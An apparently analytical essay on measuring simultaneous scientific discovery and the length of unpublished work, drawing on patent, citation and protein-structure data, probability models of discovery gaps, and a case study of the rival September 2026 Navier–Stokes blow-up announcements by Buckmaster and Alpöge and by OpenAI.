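| US patents | An interference decision | 1,329 among 6.3 million patents | 0.02% |
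| Bikard's pairs | Two papers often cited side by side | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers | 0.04% |
| Hagstrom's survey | A scientist says somebody scooped the current project | Self-reported | 1.2%, or about 2.5% per whole project |
| Protein structures | A project in a race that was close to publication | 3,279 of 67,297 projects | 5% |
| Evolutionary medicine | Two papers introduce the same new word in one year | 197 of 3,488 words | 5.6% |

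The highest rate is over 200 times the lowest, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Bikard's method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met these conditions. If one in a hundred could, the 10,927 pairs would amount to one for every 27 eligible papers, close to the rates from the surveys and the protein data.

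The patent figure is low even though Clancy treats every interference as a real duplicate and some were not. Inventors have good reason to search existing patents before they spend much on an idea. Those who find a match usually drop the idea, and a count of applications misses the people who never apply. The protein figure is higher partly because it includes both sides of each race. The chance that a rival would scoop a given project was about 3%.

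Averages also hide large differences between subjects. Protein structures that teams raced to solve averaged 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Clancy concludes that duplication is rare for a paper picked at random but fairly common for results whose importance is obvious in advance.

### Finding duplicates through citations

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026) use a newer method to search the citation record for simultaneous breakthroughs. Their paper, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, uses an *embedding*, which places each paper at a point in a mathematical space according to its direct and indirect citation links. Papers that later research uses in the same way end up close together, even if nobody cites them in the same brackets.

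The method avoids a fault in the CD index, an older measure of breakthroughs. The University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* explains that if two teams make the same discovery and one cites the other, the index can rank one paper at the top and the other at the bottom.

Kim and colleagues report that their measure reliably picks out famous breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize-winning papers, and also finds simultaneous ones.

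An outsider who has found two similar papers wants to know whether the teams worked separately. Citations can't settle that, because they show only how later researchers used the papers. Two papers can share a discovery without being independent, for example if one group splits its work between them. Because the method depends on citations, it is also of little use for two AI preprints that came out last week.

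### A register of unpublished work

None of these counts shows what the teams were doing before they published. Hill and Stein could see this for protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of over 150,000 structures.

To find a protein's shape, a team usually grows the protein into crystals, takes them to an X-ray facility, and builds a model of the molecule that fits the X-ray data. This can take months or years. Since the 1990s, most journals have required the team to deposit the structure in the archive before publishing the paper. Until publication, the archive keeps the deposit secret even from the journal's reviewers, who see only a receipt. If the team never publishes, the archive releases the structure after a year.

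Each project therefore has up to three dates:

- The *collection date* is when the team took its crystals to the X-ray facility. Teams don't have to report it, but 81% of deposits include it.
- The *deposit date* is when the team uploaded its solved structure, typically one to two years after collection and close to the day it submitted its paper.
- The *release date* is when the structure became public, usually two to six months after deposit and at about the time the paper came out.

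The time from deposit to release is close to the disclosure lag an outsider would want to know. The time from collection to deposit covers most of the working time, but it leaves out growing the crystals, which is often slow.

Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if different teams solved the structure of the same or a very similar protein and the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public. The second team had therefore finished before it could read the first team's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, and about one in eighteen had three or more teams.

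The rule doesn't prove that rivals worked fully independently, since one could have heard about another's progress at a conference. Hill and Stein think this was uncommon because the field is secretive. In their survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated their findings before a journal published them.

They also excluded races in which the two structures became public less than two weeks apart, and pairs that a journal had published together as companion papers. They wanted a clear winner in each race, and the archive releases structures only once a week. The study therefore leaves out most of what would count as near-simultaneous publication in AI, so 5% is probably too low an estimate of the share of projects that had a close rival.

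### Leiden and Irvine

Hill and Stein give the dates of one race in full. Teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both worked out how an enzyme called cytochrome P450cam fits together with its partner protein, putidaredoxin.

| | Irvine | Leiden |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 |
| Deposited structure | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 |
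| Structure became public | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 |
| Collection to deposit | 194 days | 425 days |
| Deposit to release | 84 days | 140 days |

Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, and the two teams deposited their structures a week apart. But Irvine's structure was released two months before Leiden's, so an outsider who saw only the release dates would have thought Irvine was ahead. Most of the two-month gap arose between deposit and release, while journals were handling the papers. From data collection to release, Leiden's work was private for 565 days and Irvine's for 278.

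The case also tests the method of dating a rival's start from its publication. Suppose the outsider had guessed, correctly for Irvine, that the work could take as little as 194 days. Leiden's structure came out 63 days after Irvine's, so the outsider would have concluded that Leiden started at least 131 days before Irvine's release, or by 8 February 2013. That limit is correct, but Leiden had collected its data more than a year before that date.

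Leiden's scientists learned of Irvine's paper while their own was under review, and they added a note that the two structures were essentially identical. But only a third of the scooped papers cited the winner, and under 14% of those released within a month of it did. A paper that doesn't mention its rival may have been too far along to change.

### Teams scooped before they finished

Collection dates also reveal teams that were further behind, with X-ray data collected but no structure deposited when a rival's became public. Among the projects with usable dates, Hill and Stein found 1,778 scoops of this kind, compared with 979 in which the losing team had already deposited its structure.

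Nearly two-thirds of the losing teams still had work to do when the rival published. On average, they had collected their data about 1.6 years earlier and took another 2.1 years to release their structures. The teams that had already deposited released theirs in only about four months, partly because the archive would have released them within a year anyway.

After allowing for other differences, Hill and Stein estimate that being scooped before deposit, rather than after, made a project 1.4 years longer. (They measure project length from data collection, but give the end point as the deposit in one place and the release in another.) The teams scooped before deposit seem to have used the extra time to make their papers different from the winner's. They reported more structures per paper, and their titles were more likely to mention a protein's function or mechanism. They were also more likely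 to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, and the rival's release had just given them one.

These teams had already lost the race and could still change their project, so they slowed down and broadened it, which is the opposite of a response release. But the figures cover only the teams that carried on, because a team that gave up before depositing left no record in the archive.

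In these cases the second team already had its data when the first team published, but an outsider would find this parallel work very hard to spot. When a paper appears two years after a similar one, most readers will take it for a follow-up. Subtracting the minimum production time from the later paper's publication date won't rule that out if the work could have taken less than two years.

### Does competition make projects shorter?

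In a companion paper, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, ask how competition affects the time that scientists spend on a project. They start with a model of a scientist who must decide how long to work before publishing, without knowing whether a rival exists or when it began. The scientist chooses the working time *m* that gives the highest value of

*e*^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]

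*P* is the project's potential, or the credit a perfect version would earn. *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which improves with time. The first term discounts later credit at a rate *r*. The scientist finishes first with probability π and gets a share *a* of the credit, or finishes second and gets a smaller share *b*.

Spending more time on a project raises the quality of the work but lowers the chance of finishing first. The model predicts that scientists will stop sooner if a rival is more likely to have entered, if rivals tend to start at about the same time, or if the winner gets much more of the credit. It also predicts that important projects will attract more rivals, so scientists will rush the most important work.

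To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only facts scientists knew before they started. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-ranked structures more than two months faster, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

This compares more and less promising projects, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Stronger teams might choose the promising proteins and work faster anyway. But Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that gave researchers in several fields different descriptions of how competitive a project was. Researchers who thought it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

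An important result may have taken less time than an ordinary one, so an outsider who dates hidden work from typical projects could overestimate the minimum production time for a team that was racing. The effect seems modest in this field, at a couple of months on projects that typically take one to two years from data collection to deposit.

### Do scientists know how close their rivals are?

Structural biologists overestimated their risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that somebody would scoop them before it was published. The average answer was 27%, while the archive's figure for all projects was 3%.

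Part of the gap arises because the survey described a project good enough for a leading journal, and the archive figure for similar projects was 8%. The biologists may also have been thinking of rivals whose work overlapped with theirs in ways the archive doesn't measure. Only 822 of the 8,984 people invited took part, and those who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the survey figure of 27% is more than three times the 8% for similar projects.

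They also overestimated the effect of being scooped, expecting the losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner when the actual difference was 21%. The difference grew with delay, from nothing for structures released within a month of the winner's to about 50% after eight months. A team with a finished result therefore has a good reason to publish quickly once a rival has done so.

AI researchers may misjudge their rivals too. If a lab's staff say they published early because a competitor was about to, that may be an honest account of their motives without being good evidence about the competitor.

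### What carries over to AI labs?

The archive is unusually good evidence because of two features that AI research lacks. The first is that a protein's structure has one right answer, so if two teams solve the same protein, anyone can compare their results atom by atom, and the archive groups similar proteins automatically. Two AI papers on long-text models may use different methods, training data and tests, so somebody has to read both and decide whether they have the same result. The closest equivalents in AI are proofs of well-known open problems, since a proof is either correct or not, though two teams may prove the same statement in quite different ways.

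Second, structural biologists must deposit a finished structure in an archive to publish it, and the archive then makes the structure public whether or not the paper appears. About 15% of the scooped projects never became papers, so an outsider who read only journals would not have known they existed. AI companies have no such duty, and they can stay out of ICLR's public record of rejected papers by not submitting.

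The usual delay of two to six months between the deposit and release of a protein structure is a poor guide to how long AI labs hold back results. Biologists could rarely patent a structure, so they gained mainly by publishing it, whereas an AI company can profit from a training method for years while keeping it secret. Also, only about 15% of the scientists in the sample worked at companies or non-profit laboratories.

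Some of the findings depend less on these features. The Leiden team started first and published second because its work and its journal were both slower, which can happen with any two labs. A beaten team's decision to broaden its project instead of rushing it out isn't specific to protein research either. An AI lab that loses a race might do the same, or it might drop the paper and use the method in its next model.

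Two teams that publish the same result may also be in very different positions afterwards. In his thesis, Bikard examined 39 discoveries that university and company teams had made at the same time. The company teams went on to produce more than three times as many inventions from them as the university teams did. Matching dates on two papers are therefore weak evidence that the teams will make equal progress in private afterwards.

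How secrecy affects duplication is less clear, though it seems to cause some in the patent system. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues (2020), which found that the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15% when the US patent office began publishing applications after eighteen months instead of waiting until it granted them. If AI labs publish less, they may likewise spend more time repeating each other's work.

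But researchers who can't read each other's work may also start working on different subjects. During the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, scientists on opposing sides published on increasingly different subjects. AI labs are far less isolated. They hire each other's staff, test each other's products and compete on many of the same benchmarks, so they probably have more ideas in common than wartime scientists did.

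For the same reason, the 5% rate isn't a good estimate for AI. It averages tens of thousands of structures, many of which only one team cared about, while the leading AI labs pursue a few obvious goals. Duplication is probably much more common for those goals, but nobody has been able to measure it because there is no register of finished work.

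## How can the length of hidden work be calculated?

Outsiders have no register of finished work, so they have to assume some of the inputs to estimate the length of the hidden period. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer often depends more on those assumptions than on the dates.

### Subtraction with ranges

The simplest calculation works backwards from publication:

start = publication date − disclosure lag − working time

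Suppose a paper comes out on 1 October 2026, and an outsider guesses that the disclosure lag was one to six months and the working time three to twelve. The hidden period is then four to eighteen months, so the work began between 1 April 2025 and 1 June 2026. Using only the midpoints would give 1 November 2025, without showing readers that the date could be off by up to seven months in either direction.

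The full range allows for the guesses about the lag and the working time both being wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the two are unrelated. Standard deviations, which measure how far values typically fall from their average, describe the uncertainty more realistically. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 months for the lag and 2.5 months for the working time. If the two are unrelated, the standard deviation of the hidden period is √(1.5² + 2.5²), or about 2.9 months, rather than the 4 months from simple addition.

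The larger uncertainty accounts for most of this sum. Even if the outsider learned the exact disclosure lag, the total uncertainty would fall only from 2.9 months to 2.5. Better information about embargoes and review times is therefore of limited use to someone who is this unsure how long the work took.

The lag and the working time may also be correlated, because a company might spend longer on its most valuable results and then hold them back for longer. A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation of the hidden period to 3.5 months.

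Recorded dates from structural biology provide a test of this method. Those projects typically took 14 to 30 months from data collection to release, so an outsider would subtract that interval from a release date to estimate when a team collected its data. The Leiden team's structure came out in August 2013, which puts its data collection between February 2011 and June 2012. The team collected its data in February 2012, within that range. For Irvine, the same subtraction gives December 2010 to April 2012, but the team collected its data in September 2012, five months after the end of the range.

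Irvine published first and, as one might expect, was faster than a typical team. Typical durations are therefore a poor guide to how long the first team to publish took.

### The gap between the first two teams

An outsider might try to calculate how long the hidden work took from the gap between the publication dates of two rival papers. This requires a model of how finishing times vary.

Suppose *n* teams start the same project together, and each unfinished team has the same small chance of finishing on any given day, however long it has already worked. Their finishing times then follow an *exponential distribution*. Call the average time *T*. When the first team finishes, *n* − 1 teams are still working, and together they are *n* − 1 times as likely to produce a result on a given day as one team would be. The average wait for the second result is therefore *T*/(*n* − 1), and the chance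 that it comes within a time *g* is

1 − *e*^(−(*n* − 1)*g*/*T*)

If *T* is 12 months, the average gap is three months with five teams and twelve months with two. The chance that the gap is a week or less is about 7% with five teams and 2% with two.

The same average gap can come from very different races, as these invented examples show:

| Teams | Average time *T* | Average gap | Chance of a gap within a week | First team's average working time |
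|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 3 months | 7% | 1.5 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 3 months | 7% | 2.4 months |
| 13 | 36 months | 3 months | 7% | 2.8 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 2% | 6 months |

The first three races have identical gaps, because thirteen slow teams produce results at the same rate as two fast ones once the first team has finished. An outsider who doesn't know the number of teams therefore can't work out *T* from the gap.

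The last column shows that the winner's working time hardly changes across the first three rows, although *T* varies from 3 to 36 months, because the luckiest of many slow teams finishes early. This would let us infer a short project from a short average gap, but only because the model lets a team finish on its first day. If every team instead needs at least six months before it has any chance of finishing, the winner's average working time in those rows rises to between 7.5 and 8.8 months, while the gaps stay exactly the same. The gap therefore contains no information about the minimum production time, which is usually the part an outsider cares about.

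A single gap is weak evidence even about the average gap. If two papers appear a week apart, the average gap in such races could plausibly be anywhere from two days to nine months (a 95% confidence interval). With five teams, *T* could then be anywhere from about a week to three years.

The exponential model works best for work that depends on someone having an idea, since a mathematician may be no closer to a proof after a year than after a day. It fits training runs poorly, because a run that is three-quarters done is close to finishing.

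### Finishing times that cluster around an average

For more predictable work, an outsider might assume that finishing times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent finishing times then has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and the average gap, regardless of which team finishes first, is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. With five teams, the first two finish about 0.67σ apart on average.

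The gap measures the spread in finishing times, and the average duration doesn't appear in these formulas. Two teams whose projects take six months, give or take a month, will finish about as close together as two teams whose projects take five years, give or take a month.

An outsider must assume how the spread grows with a project's duration to calculate one from the other. Suppose that many pairs of papers in some field appear one month apart on average, so the spread, σ, is about 0.89 months. If the spread is a tenth of the duration, the projects took about nine months. If it is four-tenths, they took about two. If projects instead consist of month-long steps with independent delays, the spread grows with the square root of the duration. With a standard deviation of half a month per step, the projects took about three months. The same average gap is therefore consistent with durations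 from two to nine months, and the publication dates alone don't show which estimate is right.

The teams' starting dates matter too. Leiden started 224 days before Irvine but needed 231 days longer, so the two deposits came only seven days apart. Using that gap to estimate how much research times vary would have given a figure 33 times too small.

### Response or coincidence?

A short gap may be more useful for choosing between explanations. By *Bayes' rule*, the odds of one explanation against another after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

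Suppose a team that responds to a rival's paper publishes its own within a week half the time. Among five teams that take 12 months on average, a gap that short happens by coincidence about 7% of the time. It is therefore about seven times as likely if the second team was responding as it is by coincidence.

Even if a one-week gap between rival papers is seven times as likely when the second is a response as when the timing is a coincidence, the odds of a response also depend on how common responses are. If only one pair of rival papers in ten involves a response, the gap shifts the odds from nine to one against a response to about four to three against. If both teams were writing for the same conference deadline, coincidence might produce a one-week gap half the time, as often as a response would, and the gap would then be no evidence of a response.

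A long minimum production time can reverse the result. Suppose someone claims that team B read team A's paper, then did the work and published within a week. If the work takes at least 12 weeks, this is impossible, but there may be a 1% chance that the estimate is badly wrong and B could have done the work in days. The chance of a one-week gap under this explanation then falls from 50% to 0.5%, and the evidence favours coincidence by about 15 to one.

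A response release is harder to rule out, because B has already done most of the work and only releases it sooner. But it requires a rival that was close to finishing. In the same model with five teams, there is about a 46% chance that at least one of the four remaining teams was within eight weeks of finishing. If a team that close can rush out its paper within a week, and does so half the time, a response release produces a one-week gap 23% of the time. A one-week gap is therefore still more likely under a response release than under coincidence, but by a factor of three instead of seven.

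In both explanations that remain possible when the minimum is long, B had done most of its work before A published. An outsider who only wants to know whether the teams were working in parallel therefore doesn't need to know why the papers came out together.

### A calculation from a real dispute

Researchers who accuse a company of plagiarism applied probabilities to real dates in *Error-Free Demodulation of Pixelated Interferograms* (2025). The dispute is over a method for extracting measurements from interference patterns of light. The accusation is unproven, and the calculation does little to support it.

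The researchers counted two discoveries in 74.7 months, or 0.0268 a month, which implied a 9% chance of one discovery in the relevant 3.7 months. Squaring that gave a 0.8% chance that both parties made the discovery independently. After allowing for at least three possible versions of the method, the researchers put the probability that the company had known of the earlier work at 99.91%.

The worst mistake is the last step, which confuses the chance of the coincidence if the company worked independently with the chance that the company worked independently. Calculating the second from the first requires estimates of how common copying is and how often it would produce this pattern of dates.

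The researchers were also wrong to square the 9%. Once one discovery has happened, only the other has to fall close to it, so the relevant chance is about 9%. They seem to have divided the result by nine to allow for the three versions, but two teams choosing at random among three options agree a third of the time, so the divisor should be three. They also estimated the rate from the same discoveries whose closeness they were testing, and assumed it never changed.

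With the first two corrections, the chance of coincidence is about 3%. If copying would produce such a match half the time, and one pair in a hundred like this involves copying, then the probability of copying is about 14%. Both inputs are invented, so the 14% is no more reliable than the 99.91% as a finding about the company, but it shows how much of the original certainty came from leaving those inputs out.

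### Poisson models of multiple discovery

Other researchers have looked at how many people made each discovery, and ignored the dates. Derek de Solla Price suggested that these counts might follow a *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many times something happens when each occurrence is random and independent of the others. The chance that exactly *k* people make a given discovery is then λ^*k* *e*^(−λ)/*k*!, where λ is the average number of discoverers.

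Imagine 1,000 discoveries waiting to be made and 1,000 successful efforts that fall on them at random, so that λ is 1.

| Number of discoverers | Discoveries out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 368 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 61 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 4 |

More than a quarter of the discoveries have at least two discoverers, even though nobody copied anybody and every discovery was equally likely to be made. More than a third have no discoverer, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton called these *nulltons*.

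Unlike the gap formulas, this model has long been used on real data. Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that in 1978 he found it could predict almost all the variation in the lists of multiple discoveries compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The following year he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found the most support for chance, less for the theory that discoveries are products of their time, and the least for individual genius.

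The lists contain only discoveries with two or more discoverers, so the first two rows of the table have to be estimated from the model. One way is to calculate λ from the ratio of triplets to doublets, which is λ/3 in a Poisson distribution. A list with 90 doublets and 30 triplets gives λ = 1, which implies 37% nulltons. But historians probably miss many doublets, and Simonton thought that lists undercount the cases with few discoverers. If there were really 180 doublets, λ would be 0.5 and the share of nulltons would rise to 61%.

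Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that scientists stop looking for a discovery once somebody announces it, so each discovery should make a repeat less likely. To allow for this, they proposed a "negative contagious" version of the model, in which the variance of the counts is smaller than their mean, rather than equal to it as in a simple Poisson model.

Simonton replied in 1986 that the mean and variance in the historical lists were almost the same, so the two models gave nearly identical predictions. What contagion he could find was slightly positive, the opposite of what Brannigan and Wanner needed. He had a good case on the numbers. But in the same year he also simulated six models, some of which let researchers hear of each other's successes and failures, and found that all six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of nulltons. So even a perfect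 match with the visible discoveries can't show how many remain unseen.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found evidence against the Poisson model in four datasets: Merton's 264 cases, a later list of 1,434 by Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified from citations. All four had far more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. Simonton may have been satisfied with the model because a model can fit the doublets and triplets that make up most of a list and still fit the rare cases with ten discoverers badly.

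The citation dataset is the least convincing of the four. Li and colleagues looked for influential papers that later researchers cited instead of the same older paper. Two papers can replace the same older one without containing the same discovery. Li and colleagues also count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick built their model. But the other three datasets don't depend on this method, and they have the same shape.

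One would expect a long tail if a few problems attract many teams and most attract hardly any. Fitting a single average to such a mixture gives misleading results. Suppose half of all problems are fashionable and average two discoverers each, while the other half are obscure and average 0.1. Nearly all the doublets and triplets come from the fashionable half. An outsider who estimated λ from them would get about 2 and conclude that only 14% of the problems remained unsolved, when the true figure would be 52%.

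The wrong model can also produce false findings. The Scholarly Kitchen (2022) describes a reanalysis of a paper on Twitter and citations. The paper had used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean, on data where the two differed. Of the tests in the reanalysis, only the Poisson one gave a statistically significant result. The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which lets the variance exceed the mean.

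### Problems that get easier

A Poisson model can also describe when discoveries happen. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, was puzzled that a theorem could stay open for decades and then receive two independent proofs at almost the same time. His fellow computer scientist Ken Regan offered a model in the same post. Suppose that λ other researchers would be expected to find a proof in a period *T*, and that news of the first proof takes a time *u* to spread, after which nobody's work counts as independent. The chance of a second independent proof is then

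1 − *e*^(−λ*u*/*T*)

With *u* at three months, *T* at ten years and λ at 0.5, this comes to 1.2%. Regan then tried it on five famous results that each had two discoverers. The problems had taken about 27 years on average to solve once clearly stated, which he rounded to 25. Allowing a year for the news to spread, he estimated that about 4% of prominent theorems should have two independent proofs. Lipton thought the real share was higher in the fields he knew best.

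The mathematician Tim Gowers commented that treating the proofs as independent random events was "obviously wrong", because new results give everybody better tools and make a problem easier. For example, if proofs of a theorem arrive at a constant rate of one every 25 years, the chance of a second within a year of the first is about 4%. If a new technique has just raised the rate to one every two years, the chance is 39%. An outsider who looked only at how long the problem had been open would underestimate the chance of a second proof by a factor of ten.

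A comment on Lipton's post describes an extreme case. In late September and early October 1984, a journal received four announcements of the same new polynomial for telling knots apart, all within a few days and each from a different group. The editors concluded that all four groups had worked independently, inspired by Vaughan Jones's earlier work on knots, and published a joint paper with six authors. The commenter thought that somebody could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. At a constant rate of one discovery every 20 years, the chance that three more would arrive within two weeks of the first would be about one in a billion, so by the reasoning in the plagiarism dispute, at least three of the groups must have been cheating.

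In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2018) calls this kind of trigger an "unlocking idea" and regards Regan's model as tongue-in-cheek. His examples show that the effect can take years. A breakthrough in 2005 on the gaps between prime numbers led to independent advances by Yitang Zhang and James Maynard in 2013. Three separate proofs of a theorem in algebra appeared around 2003, and all relied on a classification published in 1987.

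Whitty also suggests that simultaneous discovery is less likely when a proof needs a long and difficult body of theory, because only a few people can use that theory and they tend to coordinate. Few organisations can afford to train the largest AI models, too, but they are rivals and have less reason to divide problems among themselves.

### Estimating what nobody has published

Ecologists use *capture–recapture* to estimate the number of animals they can't count directly. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check how many have marks. If 40% do, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

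The same arithmetic could in principle estimate how many results exist in a field, including unpublished ones. Suppose a court case reveals a list of 20 results that a lab had reached privately. The public literature on the same subject contains 30 results, and 12 appear on both lists. The lab had therefore reached 12 of the 30 public results, or 40%. If it had also reached 40% of everything, its 20 results imply a total of

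20 × 30 / 12 = 50

The two lists together contain 38 different results, so if there are 50 in total, 12 should be on neither list. Adding the eight unpublished results that this lab knows about would bring the number of unpublished results to 20.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, numbers this small make the estimate depend heavily on chance. An overlap of ten instead of twelve would raise the estimated total to 60, and a 95% range for this example is about 38 to 62.

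The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a public result is no more likely than any other to be on the lab's list. AI labs clearly violate this assumption because they share knowledge, tools and interests with outside researchers. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) attributes repeated discoveries to these shared factors. A lab may also have published some of the results on its list, which puts them on both lists.

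All of this makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Suppose there are 100 results. Two independent lists of 20 and 30 would share about six. If common interests double the overlap to 12, the formula gives 50, half the true total. The mixture of fashionable and obscure problems caused the same kind of error in the Poisson model, where it made the unsolved share look too small.

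The estimated total would instead be far too high if the lab's list contained only its secrets. A company has no reason to keep guarding a method that a rival has already published, so such a list would overlap very little with the literature. With no overlap, the formula gives an infinite number of results.

Biologists routinely use capture–recapture to estimate the size of wildlife populations. Applying it to AI research would require a list from inside a company, and an outsider with that list would learn more by reading it than by using the formula.

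### Which coincidences get noticed?

All of these calculations can be biased by how an outsider finds the cases. Suppose 200 pairs of teams race each year, and each pair has a 2% chance of finishing within a week of each other, as two teams with an average time of 12 months would. About four pairs a year will finish that close together by luck, and the chance of at least one is 98%. People will discuss those four and forget the rest, so someone who calculates the odds for one of them will get 2% and think it needs a special explanation.

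Cases that attract attention are also useless for estimating the typical gap. Suppose people notice a coincidence only when two papers appear less than four weeks apart. The noticed gaps will average 1.9 weeks if the true average is three months, and 2.0 weeks if it is a year. An outsider who averages the noticed gaps is therefore measuring how close together papers must appear for people to remark on them.

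Regan's estimate has a related problem. He took his waiting times from five results that Lipton listed because each had two discoverers, so the sample excluded theorems with only one proof and problems that were still open.

A systematic search avoids relying on famous anecdotes, but its results need careful checking. Kim and colleagues examined 80 papers and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of those had a counterpart from a different team. In the other 30, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers. The 34 also acknowledged their rivals in the text or the citations. Many teams don't, as the protein races showed, so a search that relies on acknowledgements will miss some real pairs.

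Abandoned projects are harder to recover because they leave no paper. Suppose five teams are racing, each taking 12 months on average to finish, and the last three give up once two papers are out. The average gap between those two papers is three months. An outsider who saw two papers and assumed two teams would calculate an average time of three months, a quarter of the true figure. If all four rivals give up when the first paper appears, the outsider sees only one paper and has no gap to measure.

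## What lay behind the two fluid-equation announcements of September 2026?

In September 2026, two teams announced closely related results on fluid flow about twelve hours apart. They disputed the credit, and each publicly explained what it had done and when. Outsiders can check their estimates against those dates.

### The equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, which can't be squeezed into a smaller volume, mathematicians write them as

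∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Setting *ν* to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

In a *blow-up*, or singularity, a fluid starts out moving smoothly, but within a finite time its speed, or the rate at which its speed changes from point to point, grows without limit. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

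In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a blow-up. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says the institute's official statement gives four ways to win. Two are proofs that smooth flow lasts forever. The other two, lettered C and D, are proofs that it can break down, and these may include an outside force acting on the fluid.

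The force has to be smooth, which is the hard part. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had come close by stacking infinitely many layers of flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. By 2023 they had constructed a blow-up of this kind for a version of the Euler equations. Both teams of September 2026 built on their work and said they had made the force smooth.

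### What each team proved

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, describe their work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. They released one result for the three-dimensional Euler equations and two for simpler fluid models, each with a smooth force. OpenAI released two results of its own.

| Equations | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
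|---|---|---|
| Euler | Blow-up with a smooth force | Blow-up with no force |
| Navier–Stokes | Only an unverified, unreleased proof for an easier version | Blow-up with a smooth force |

The teams therefore published different theorems. OpenAI's Euler claim is stronger, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. OpenAI still recognised the pair's priority for the forced Euler result and claimed priority only for Navier–Stokes.

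### The two timelines

OpenAI gave its dates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The pair's dates come from Buckmaster, as quoted in Quanta Magazine and in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to August | Slow progress for most of a year | |
| 15 August | Get the forced Euler result | |
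| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour and launches its agents |
| 5 September | | Has a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI | Finishes verifying the proof in Lean |
| 7 September | Publish just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes about 12 hours later |

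Outsiders can confirm only the last two rows. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), posted about the pair's results at 04:27 UTC on 8 September (00:27 in New York). The earlier dates come only from the teams themselves, though OpenAI's are at least consistent with each other. Its agents must have started on the afternoon or evening of 1 September for an 88-hour search to end on 5 September and a further 17 hours of Lean work to end on 6 September. OpenAI says it heard the rumour on 1 September.

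OpenAI didn't say which stage of training began on 28 August. A model could hardly go from untrained to record mathematical results in four days, so the date probably marks the start of a late stage in training a model that OpenAI already had.

It is also easy to confuse with the start of the project. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI deployed the agents on 28 August. If that were right, the agents would have finished by 1 September, about when OpenAI says it first heard the rumour, so the rumour couldn't have prompted the search.

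Buckmaster and Alpöge finished three weeks before OpenAI did, but the announcements came only twelve hours apart because the teams had been talking. Buckmaster says that OpenAI proposed publishing a day after the pair, and that he declined. He and Alpöge then published in a hurry. Tao (2026) wrote that "they had to release far earlier than planned due to external events", and Buckmaster called one of the three papers "AI slop". Their publication was a response release, even though OpenAI hadn't published anything yet.

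OpenAI's work was hidden for a week, from launch to announcement, and about half of that was working time. The pair's work was hidden for most of a year, and the last 23 days were disclosure lag.

### Was OpenAI's proof independent?

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after it heard about the pair. Buckmaster says OpenAI's staff eventually accepted this on the phone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models had made the company curious whether its own could do the same. The two sides disagree about what other information reached OpenAI.

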